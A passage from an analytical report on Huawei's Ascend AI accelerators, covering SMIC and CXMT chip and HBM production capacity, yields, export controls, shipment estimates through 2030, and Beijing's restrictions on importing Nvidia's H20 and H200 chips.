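Much of Nvidia's lead comes from the more advanced processes used to make its chips. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits about 224 million. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so Epoch AI expects it to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm this decade. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by only about 20%, while TSMC moves on to a 1.6 nm-class process that Nvidia will use for Feynman.

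A 20% gain in density cannot produce the fourfold gain in speed that Huawei plans between the 950 and the 970. Most of the rest must come from more silicon in each chip, either in larger dies or in more dies side by side in one package. Each added die or memory stack makes the assembly more likely to fail, and a failed package with more parts wastes more. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. The largest package that TSMC can assemble will grow from 5.5 times the area of a full-size die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

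Epoch AI expects SMIC to make Huawei's 960 on the same process as the 950. Unless Huawei has greatly improved the design, the 960 will need nearly twice the wafer area to double the 950's speed, so each wafer will yield about as much computing power as before. Customers could use one 960 instead of linking two 950s, but a factory short of wafers could make only about half as many 960s as 950s.

### LogicFolding

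Huawei's long-term answer is a technique it calls LogicFolding, which splits a chip's circuits between two dies and bonds one on top of the other, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Signals that used to travel across the die can pass to the layer above, and the shorter wires save power and let the chip run faster. Dense copper contacts join the layers, because the solder bumps that hold HBM stacks together are too large and far apart.

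Huawei is trying the method on phones first. It reports that its 2026 Kirin phone chip, which is partly folded, has 54% more transistors per unit of area, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed.

A phone chip is much easier to fold into a stack of two dies than an accelerator is. It draws about 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds, and heat is harder to remove from a stack. Yield is a bigger obstacle, because a stack works only if both dies do. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from phone dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid some of this waste.

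The first folded Ascend, the 990, is due in 2030. Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 by stacking 5 nm-class dies, though the stacked chips would still trail a true 1.4 nm chip on power, yield and cost. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack the dies of Feynman in 2028, and would start from a much denser process. Epoch AI estimates that Feynman would have over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for an unfolded Ascend on N+4.

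City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that the Ascend 970 and 980 will use a new "Tao architecture". Huawei uses that name, after the Greek letter tau, for its whole effort to cut the time data spends in computing and in transit, so the name doesn't necessarily mean that stacking will come earlier.

The machines that bond dies are mostly outside the US export controls. Besi, a Dutch company and the leading maker of one type, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Washington could try to restrict these machines, which would give it something new to bargain with, but it would need Dutch help again.

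### Linking weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by joining more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, connects 384 of its 910C chips by optical links so they work like one computer running at about 300 PFLOPS. Nvidia's main system, the NVL72, connects 72 chips in one rack. According to Tom's Hardware, the Huawei system draws nearly four times as much power as the comparable Nvidia one.

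For its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, Xu announced up to 8,192 of the 950DTs in 160 cabinets. He claimed 6.7 times the computing power of the Nvidia system due in late 2026, but with 57 times as many processors. According to Peddie (2025), in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super*, Huawei needs 160 cabinets to reach 16,000 PFLOPS at 4-bit precision, while Nvidia needs five to reach 18,000.

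Larger systems also make communication between chips harder. In an NVL72, every chip can send data to any other at 900 GB/s, even when all 72 are sending at once. Speed falls to 100 GB/s only when data leaves the rack. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so it connects them in a hierarchy of 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod of 1,024, and eight pods to the full system. Each chip can put 1 TB/s into the network, but data going to a distant chip crosses several shared links, and any of them may be congested.

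Programmers therefore have to place each job so that the heaviest traffic stays between neighbouring chips. Otherwise, chips sit idle waiting for data and the system runs below its peak speed. Epoch AI cannot estimate how far below, because Huawei does not publish the necessary figures, such as how fast one half of the system can send data to the other.

Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement well. They contain many sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few for each token. Spreading the experts over many chips gives each chip less to store and compute. Messages between chips are frequent but tiny, so low bandwidth between distant chips matters little.

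Huawei now seems to be selling smaller systems than it promised. It lists the Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 64 or 1,024 chips and at most 1,000 PFLOPS at 8-bit, an eighth of what Xu announced. A 1,024-chip system is a single pod, without the top level of the hierarchy. The state news agency Xinhua also gives 1,024 chips as the maximum for that generation. Xu had planned a 960 system with 15,488 chips, but the Atlas 960E, which Huawei launched in September 2026, has at most 4,096, according to Huawei (2026). Huawei may have decided that the extra chips did not justify the cost of connecting them, though it may still release the larger versions.

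The 960E does have a better network. Huawei moved the parts that turn electrical signals into light to within a few centimetres of the processors. It claims this saves more than 550 kilowatts per system and doubles the time between faults. Customers can also connect these systems into clusters of up to a million chips.

### CANN and CUDA

Most AI software runs on Nvidia's chips through CUDA, programming tools Nvidia has refined for many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018, and Epoch AI judges it to be years behind. Software can matter as much as hardware. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another.

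DeepSeek ran into the shortcomings of Huawei's CANN software when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

In August 2025 Xu promised that Huawei would publish most of CANN's source code by the end of that year, and Huawei now describes CANN as open source with contributions from outside developers. The Ascend 950 supports the programming style on which Nvidia built CUDA, though this takes up some die area. Earlier Ascend chips did not, so engineers could not easily move their Nvidia code to them.

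The number of people who use CANN is unclear. Tom's Hardware puts the number of developers above four million, while Wang said in September 2026 that the Ascend ecosystem had 5,270 monthly active developers. The first figure may include everyone who ever registered, and the second is probably closer to the number who regularly build for Ascend.

DeepSeek has done more than most to close the gap between Chinese accelerators and Nvidia's. Before releasing V4 in April 2026, it gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access so that engineers could tune the model for Ascend. By early October it had also introduced tools to make Ascend easier for other developers to use, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

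HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, argues that software was always the main obstacle and that the obstacle has shrunk over the past 18 months because leading labs rely less on CUDA's special features. HiSilicon has a commercial interest in this claim, but DeepSeek's work on V4 supports it for running models.

Nvidia's software improved partly because demanding customers kept finding faults in it, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei's software. For now, it finds, those labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. According to ServerNews, Xu concedes that Chinese accelerators are slower than imported ones but says buyers can count on the supply.

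### Training and running models

Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's for running models sooner than for training them. Running a model takes a fairly small group of chips. Engineers can tune the software once and use it for millions of queries, and a chip that fails interrupts only the queries it was handling. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so one failed chip or slow link can hold up the whole group. Researchers also keep changing the training code, and the maturity of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, helps most with this work.

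Huawei comes closest to Nvidia in memory bandwidth, which limits much of inference. Its 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 but only 15% of its 4-bit speed. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. The 950DT price is a guess, and the comparison leaves out software, power and floor space.

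Huawei's release order also favoured inference. The 950PR came out about nine months before the planned date for the 950DT. Meanwhile, Tom's Hardware notes, Chinese firms that wanted to train large models at home faced limits that an inference chip could not remove. Huawei has reversed the order for the 960, with the training chip due two quarters before the inference chip. Huawei says the new system has 2.3 times the training performance of the Atlas 950 on models with ten trillion parameters, according to NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026). No outsider has confirmed Huawei's launch claims.

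Among Huawei's Chinese rivals, Cambricon specialises in accelerators, and Hygon makes them alongside server processors. Alibaba and Baidu have their own chip units, T-Head and Kunlunxin, whose products they can use in their own data centres. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Huawei's 950PR was the only Chinese processor with an 8-bit mode, which would have given Huawei a clear advantage when DeepSeek released V4. Moore Threads, a smaller Chinese designer, plans a cluster of 100,000 chips with the cloud arm of the retailer JD, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026).

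For a firm that mainly runs models for users, an H200 will offer little that a 960DT does not, if Huawei can supply enough 960DTs. A lab that trains models has more reason to want the H200, because Nvidia's CUDA software works, engineers know it, and Nvidia's chips have already completed the largest training runs. Even with the same speed on paper, the 960DT will have no such record when it goes on sale.

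## How many accelerators China can make

Huawei cannot yet fill its orders at home. In the autumn of 2026 its rotating chairman Eric Xu said it had no plan to export accelerators in volume because Chinese demand exceeded its supply, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that Huawei had recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce. DeepSeek alone wants at least 160,000 of these chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

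An accelerator needs working logic dies, memory and a package that joins them, and a shortage of any one limits output. Huawei obtained large numbers of dies and memory stacks from abroad before US rules cut off most of that supply, and it has been using them up since. Without them, its output depends mainly on SMIC for the dies and on CXMT, China's leading memory maker, for the high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

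### Dies

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, a design firm that hid Huawei's role as the customer.

These dies could account for every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate shipments of 507,000 in 2024, mostly of the 910B, which uses one die. For 2025 they forecast 805,000, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C. Together these chips contain about two million dies. Even if packaging ruined a fifth of the chips, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have needed only about 2.5 million dies.

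Shipments in those years are therefore weak evidence of how well SMIC makes Ascend dies. The Council on Foreign Relations suspects that SMIC made few or none of the dies for the 910B and 910C. Patel and colleagues think SMIC was already producing them in bulk and would make enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs. The Ascend 950 is a better test because Epoch AI expects it to depend much more on SMIC, and Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026.

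SMIC's weak point is yield. The rule behind Epoch AI's phone-chip example is

**Y = e^(−A × D)**

where Y is the share of dies that work, A the area of the die and D the average number of defects per unit of area. A 70% yield on a die of 137 square millimetres implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. A die of 800 square millimetres would then have about two defects on average, hence the 12% yield, and the 950's smaller dies would reach 35%. Nobody outside SMIC knows the true defect rate.

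Even at these yields, SMIC has wafers to spare. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 143 dies of the 950's size, of which about 50 would work, enough for 25 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million 950s in 2026, which would take about 4,400 wafers a month after packaging losses. It also expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs. If SMIC had to make all the dies for the 910Cs, it would need another 6,300 wafers a month, more than for the 950s because the 910C's dies are larger and fail more often.

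Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call this estimate conservative. SMIC also uses that capacity for Cambricon's accelerators and for phone processors, which are smaller and make better business sense at its current yields. But Huawei's 2026 accelerator output would take less than a quarter of the capacity SMIC had at the start of that year.

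Huawei is also building its own factories. According to Patel and colleagues, it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after it had bought almost none. These factories and SMIC's still rely on foreign machines. ASML's NXT:1980 lithography machine can print 7 nm-class chips, and in September 2025 ASML could still sell it to China, including to some SMIC sites.

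### Memory

Memory is much scarcer. Until the US ban took effect at the end of 2024, Samsung sold HBM to Chinese customers who passed it on to Huawei. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks from all suppliers, including 11.4 million from Samsung. Samsung shipped seven million of its stacks between 2 December, when the ban was announced, and 31 December, the deadline for full compliance. A 910C uses eight stacks, so those seven million could supply 875,000 chips, more than Huawei shipped in all of 2025.

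Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 45 million GB of this stockpile left at the end of 2025, enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. It assumes 16 GB per stack and an 80% share for Huawei, or about 166 million GB. Huawei had used roughly 122 million GB of that, including memory in packages that failed. Epoch AI adds smuggled memory from 2025, enough for another 150,000 chips, and expects Huawei to finish the stockpile during 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected it to run out a year earlier.

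The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of this calculation. Analysts suspect two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, of sending HBM to China. Epoch AI assumed that the unusual rise in their revenue came from HBM sales, converted it to gigabytes at $15 per GB, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues think this route closed after they exposed it in 2025.

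Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) report in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that some Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3 in June 2026 through foreign offices or partners in third countries. Some intermediaries ship partly assembled modules that do not count as finished processors, and the buyers remove the HBM and mount it on Chinese chips.

CXMT makes DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, which manufacturers stack to make HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that it used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, which would raise CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers from 1% to 12%.

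Much of that silicon will be wasted at first. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 with yields of about 35% for the memory dies and 70% for stacking, so about a quarter of the potential output would work. Stacking can crack or warp the thin dies, and taller stacks are harder to make.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. Memory prices have soared, and a wafer used for ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as much saleable memory as one used for HBM and earns a better margin. CXMT's prospectus for its 2026 stock market listing lists no HBM project. Wang and colleagues raised their HBM forecast to allow for government pressure, since CXMT's state shareholders want Chinese accelerators as well as profits.

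*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had reportedly begun "risk production" of HBM3E, an early run before the process is fully qualified. Huawei designs its own HBM but has not said who makes it. The report casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei would build 240,000 950DTs in 2026 with memory from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese producer. Either production rose sharply late in the year, Huawei built fewer 950DTs, or it relied more on foreign memory.

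Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Only 16% of Huawei's chips would use Chinese HBM. Half would be 950PRs, which use slower memory that CXMT can make in large quantities. The remaining 510,000 would use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. They would provide about 44% of Huawei's computing output for the year because most would be 910Cs, the fastest chips Huawei makes by Epoch AI's measure.

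### Packaging and delivery

Packaging is the step where China depends least on foreign companies. Chip firms have outsourced assembly to JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and JCET and Tongfu are now also developing the processes that turn CXMT's wafers into HBM stacks. Some of the equipment is foreign, but US controls don't cover most of it. Packaging could limit production more as Huawei puts more silicon and memory into each chip.

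Huawei also sells complete systems, which need network switches and ordinary server processors as well as accelerators. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC made both of these other parts for Huawei, which ordered them through shell companies, and that one of the server processors used TSMC's 5 nm process. If tighter US rules for foundries stop this, SMIC will have to make these parts too. SMIC seems to have enough spare wafers, so losing TSMC would slow Huawei's accelerator production only if SMIC's yields are much worse than outsiders think.

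### Why the estimates differ

Public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to more than 800,000 chips. The Council on Foreign Relations cites the lowest estimate, from the US Commerce Department, and another of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. The Council's own two scenarios run to 2027. The table lists dies separately from finished chips.

| Estimate | Date | Unit | Number | Method |
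|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | Finished Huawei chips | 200,000 in 2025 | Official statement |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | Finished Huawei chips | 300,000–400,000 in 2025 | Company plans |
| Patel and colleagues | Sept 2025 | Dies from TSMC | Over 2.9 million in total | Supply-chain research |
| Patel and colleagues | Sept 2025 | Dies from SMIC | Enough for about 1.5 million chips in 2025 | Model of capacity and yield |
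| Patel and colleagues | Sept 2025 | Finished Huawei chips | 805,000 in 2025; 250,000–300,000 in 2026 from CXMT's HBM | Model of dies and memory |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median | Dec 2025 | Finished Huawei chips | 400,000 in 2025; 1 million in 2026; 2 million in 2027 | Top of the public estimates, extended |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high | Dec 2025 | Finished Huawei chips | 800,000 in 2025; 2 million in 2026; 4 million in 2027 | Double the median |
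| Epoch AI | 2026 | Finished Huawei chips | 800,000 in 2025; 1.5 million in 2026 | Sum of chips by memory source |

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. For 2025, a count of chips China made without foreign parts would be far lower than a count of chips Huawei assembled from TSMC dies and Samsung memory. The Commerce Department may have meant the first, but its number would still not be a good guide to what Chinese buyers could get.

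Confusion between years may explain another gap between estimates. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025 to SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work. Their own report gives 805,000 for that year, and the lower number closely matches their forecast of how many chips CXMT's memory could support in 2026.

The forecasts for 2026 differ mainly in how much memory they include from sources other than CXMT. Patel and colleagues assumed that Huawei would have no stockpile left and no smuggled HBM, and they dismissed ordinary memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then used ordinary memory for half its planned output. Epoch AI forecasts 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, close to the earlier forecast of 250,000 to 300,000, but it assumes a version of the 950DT with only 96 GB of memory, compared with 128 GB for the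 910C. Epoch AI therefore expects a slower start from Chinese HBM makers than Patel and colleagues did.

### Checking the estimates against shipments

The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports the research firm IDC's count of accelerators shipped in China in 2025, which gives an outside check. The total was about 4 million, of which Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million and Chinese vendors 1.65 million, including about 812,000 from Huawei. Huawei's number almost exactly matches the estimates by Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI. It is also close to the high scenario that the Council on Foreign Relations had called very aggressive. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 was too low by a factor of four, unless it excluded chips with foreign parts.

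IDC counted 2.008 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, including 678,000 from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025, while Nvidia's fell by 44%. Alibaba's T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

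Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will ship 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, which would require it to ship about 930,000 in the second half. IDC expects the whole market to grow by 19% in 2026. If it does and Huawei keeps the same share, Huawei would ship about 1.35 million. If its shipments instead grow as much from the first half to the second as they did in 2025, it would ship about 1.5 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei also expected 1.5 million. Epoch AI's forecast looks plausible but slightly high, particularly if Chinese HBM is late.

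Xu claimed at the end of September 2026 that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China. He gave no sales figures and, ServerNews reports, conceded that statistics on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. IDC counted Nvidia 106,000 chips ahead in the first half of the year, but Xu's claim could still hold for the third quarter, because Huawei's shipments were rising fast while Nvidia's were falling fast. *Дозапрещались* (2026) puts Huawei at 50% of the market and Nvidia at 8%, citing unnamed organisations and Huawei's annual conference. In the first half of the year, 8% of IDC's total would have been about 160,000 chips, less than a quarter of its count for Nvidia.

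Market shares by number of chips are also a poor guide to computing power. IDC does not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled chips. If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were H20s, they would provide about 0.1 million H100e, less than half of what Huawei's 572,000 chips would provide even if all of those were 950PRs. If the Nvidia chips were as powerful as the H200, they would provide more than twice as much as Huawei's.

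Huawei's output is small next to Nvidia's worldwide output by any estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it will be less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, or at most 6% allowing for the margin of error. Perry World House says less than 1%, but it counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of all Huawei's American competitors.

### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Once the foreign HBM is gone, Huawei may make fewer chips than it does now. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone would be enough for about 1 million H100e in 2028. That is roughly a million Ascend 960s, a third fewer chips than in 2026. Each 960 is twice as fast at arithmetic as a full 950DT, but it uses 288 GB of HBM, three times as much as the 950DTs Epoch AI expects in 2026. CXMT's growth in HBM output would therefore go into better-equipped chips rather than more of them. Huawei could beat the estimate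 by again building some chips with ordinary memory, and the 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, may be one.

The Council on Foreign Relations assumes much faster growth, to between two and four million chips in 2027. It extended its 2025 estimates without modelling the memory supply, and used the higher number to test whether even an implausible increase would let Huawei catch Nvidia. The memory that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to make in 2027 would not be enough for that increase.

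Epoch AI assumes that in 2030 China will have capacity for two million DRAM wafers a month and will use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Some analysts expect capacity for only 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month. Epoch AI's assumptions give 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, or 3 to 4.5 million Ascend 980s if that chip is eight times as fast as the 950 and has 384 GB of memory. Huawei has not published the 980's specifications.

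SMIC's wafers may become scarce again in that scenario. An Ascend 980 would need about 5,300 square millimetres of working silicon if SMIC's next process is 20% denser and Huawei's designs don't become more efficient. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, making 3 to 4.5 million of them would take 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month, which is at least all the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have in 2027. Yields of 70% would halve the number of wafers needed. The million 960s projected for 2028 would need only about 8,000 wafers a month.

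Forecasts by investors and by Huawei sound more optimistic because they measure self-sufficiency rather than output. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet about 86% of China's demand for AI chips by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. That figure is a share of spending, so Chinese firms could reach it while still having far less computing power than they want. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70% self-sufficiency across the semiconductor industry by 2028. Reaching an average of 70% would not help much if HBM and lithography were in the other 30%.

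### What could break the projections

Faster growth in HBM output would change these estimates the most. CXMT could double its HBM output without new machines by raising its yield from 25% to 50%, and the government could order it to shift more wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Its total capacity is also growing faster than expected. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast 490,000 wafers a month in 2030, and nine months later Wang and colleagues expected 500,000 by the end of 2028. Tom's Hardware reports that the three factories CXMT is building or planning could take it past 600,000. CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, so it can afford an unprofitable HBM line if Beijing insists.

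Huawei is also trying to make HBM in a different way. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), the preliminary programme of a chip conference in 2027 lists a Huawei design that moves data over 4,096 connections at once, twice as many as the HBM4 standard. The design bonds whole wafers directly to each other, five in a stack, whereas conventional HBM links its layers with metal-filled holes through the silicon.

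Wafer-to-wafer bonding is risky when yields are low. A maker that stacks separate dies can test them first and throw out the bad ones, but when whole wafers are bonded, every bad die ends up in a stack. At the 35% yield that Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT's memory dies, only about one stack in 200 would have five good layers. At a 90% yield, nearly 60% of stacks would. Huawei would need much better memory dies, or spare circuits that can replace faulty ones, before wafer-to-wafer bonding could raise its output.

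In the autumn of 2026 Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged that Chinese chipmakers still lacked extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines and relied on deep ultraviolet ones, according to Kiến Thức. Epoch AI expects no usable Chinese-made EUV machine until after 2030. An earlier breakthrough would let SMIC make denser dies with fewer steps, but it would do little for Huawei's output before 2028, while memory is the limit. CXMT also makes its memory without EUV machines. It says its newest DRAM process uses quadruple patterning, and Micron made a comparable generation without EUV.

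Gaps in the equipment controls help both companies. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands tend to follow new US restrictions about six months later or not at all, and Chinese firms use the delay to order years' worth of machines. In September 2025 neither country had rules matching the American ones on re-exports, so a restricted machine could reach China through a third country. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the US to blacklist it, which did not happen.

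Smuggled HBM has a more immediate effect, since Huawei can use it within months, but the quantities needed are huge. Smuggling ten times its domestic supply in 2028 would cost Huawei more than $40 billion at Epoch AI's conservative price. Wang and colleagues add that the three big HBM makers have less reason to risk breaking the rules for Chinese customers because they are so short of memory.

Tighter allied controls would lower the projections. The most useful target is probably the equipment that etches the vertical holes through HBM dies. Epoch AI lists the equipment from the American supplier, Lam Research, as controlled, but not that from its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron. The machines that bond whole wafers are also uncontrolled and come mainly from the Austrian company EV Group. Huawei needs them for both its new HBM and its folded processors. Stockpiles would delay the effect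 of new controls, and announcing a ban before it takes effect would give buyers time to stockpile more, as happened in December 2024, when Samsung shipped seven million HBM stacks.

### Which control binds hardest

Of the US chip controls, the HBM ban limits China's accelerator production most today. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 using only Chinese memory, but more than five million if it had enough memory for every advanced die China could produce. Beijing seems to agree, since in the 2025 trade talks it asked Washington to relax the HBM controls and did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

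The HBM ban will matter less as CXMT grows. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei into how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte. For chips with Chinese HBM, Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to nine times, because Nvidia gets ever faster dies from TSMC and Huawei cannot. Access to a foreign foundry would therefore be worth more to Huawei in 2028 than in 2026, although some of Nvidia's advantage comes from its designs.

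The equipment controls will probably limit China's accelerator production most around 2030. By then, Huawei could have enough HBM for several million chips a year, and it would need far more silicon from SMIC for each one. SMIC could supply that silicon only by adding machines or improving its yields. The controls already slow CXMT, whose HBM yields are poor partly because it cannot buy some tools. The sooner China gets the machines by building them, smuggling them or buying them from a US ally, the sooner the HBM ban will lose its force.

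## Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips since 2025

Since the summer of 2025, Chinese officials have discouraged, blocked or rationed purchases of almost every Nvidia chip that Washington allows China to buy, even though the country is short of accelerators. They have published very little about these decisions. Officials summon companies or instruct them in private, and customs officers enforce the restrictions at the ports, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people quoted in the press.

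### From the H20 to the H200

Beijing's restrictions began within weeks of Washington's promise in July 2025 to resume licensing the H20. At the end of that month the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over suspected security weaknesses in the chip, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Members of the US Congress had been calling for location tracking in exported chips, and the regulator wanted to know whether the H20 had hidden functions. Nvidia denied that it did.

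In August officials advised companies to avoid the H20. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* describes a directive, issued on security grounds, that pushed Chinese firms to stop buying Nvidia chips. Nvidia had promised its Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s. It halted production, which left finished dies unused at Amkor, the American company that packages them.

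Nvidia also had a weaker card for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D. In September the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large firms to stop testing it and cancel their orders. According to the newspaper, officials had asked Chinese chipmakers how their products compared with Nvidia's and had concluded that these were now as good as anything US rules let Nvidia sell in China. In October the newspaper reported that customs officers were checking chip shipments at major ports, at first to make sure firms had stopped ordering the two Nvidia models and later to catch smuggled chips as well.

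The next restriction covered data centres built with public money. James reports that Beijing bars foreign accelerators from them. According to a Reuters report of November 2025, projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed, while officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

In December, Trump announced that he would allow H200 exports to China, so Beijing had to decide whether to let companies buy a much better chip. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the agencies asked the companies how many H200s they wanted and what for, and considered letting firms import them only if they also invested in Chinese accelerators.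 Beijing had already used this method to steer purchases of servers and data-centre parts. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports a stricter proposal to require each H200 purchase to include a set ratio of domestic chips. At the time, Nvidia planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock before the Lunar New Year.

In January 2026 Beijing seemed to agree to the import of several hundred thousand H200s, according to Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. James puts the number above 400,000. But each purchase still needed the NDRC's approval, and in May Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the H200 had yet to earn the company any revenue in China. Two months later Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the quantity shipped was "trivial",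 according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

Jensen Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, but IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. IDC may have included smuggled chips or cards too weak to need a licence, and Huang was presumably referring to the accelerators that Nvidia sells openly to data centres.

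### Rationing and the Hong Kong stock

In July 2026 Beijing began to ease the restrictions. The technology publication The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s to train models. The total might be under 200,000. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) notes that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors.

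ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August, the first real deliveries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports* (2026). Washington had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 each. Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland, and regulators suggested Hong Kong. Nvidia then held about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

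About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by CNA (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each by then, and small quantities had come in through intermediaries, but Beijing still had not approved bulk imports.

Far fewer H200s have reached the mainland than Chinese firms ordered or Washington licensed:

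| Stage | Date | Number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms' orders for H200s | December 2025 | Over 2 million | ServerNews |
| Sales for which Nvidia and AMD sought US licences | By 11 May 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Broadband Breakfast |
| Sales that BIS licensed | By 11 May 2026 | 879,868 | Broadband Breakfast |
| H200s Beijing was expected to allow for training | July 2026 | Possibly under 200,000 | CNA |
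| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | November 2026 | About 600,000 | CNA |
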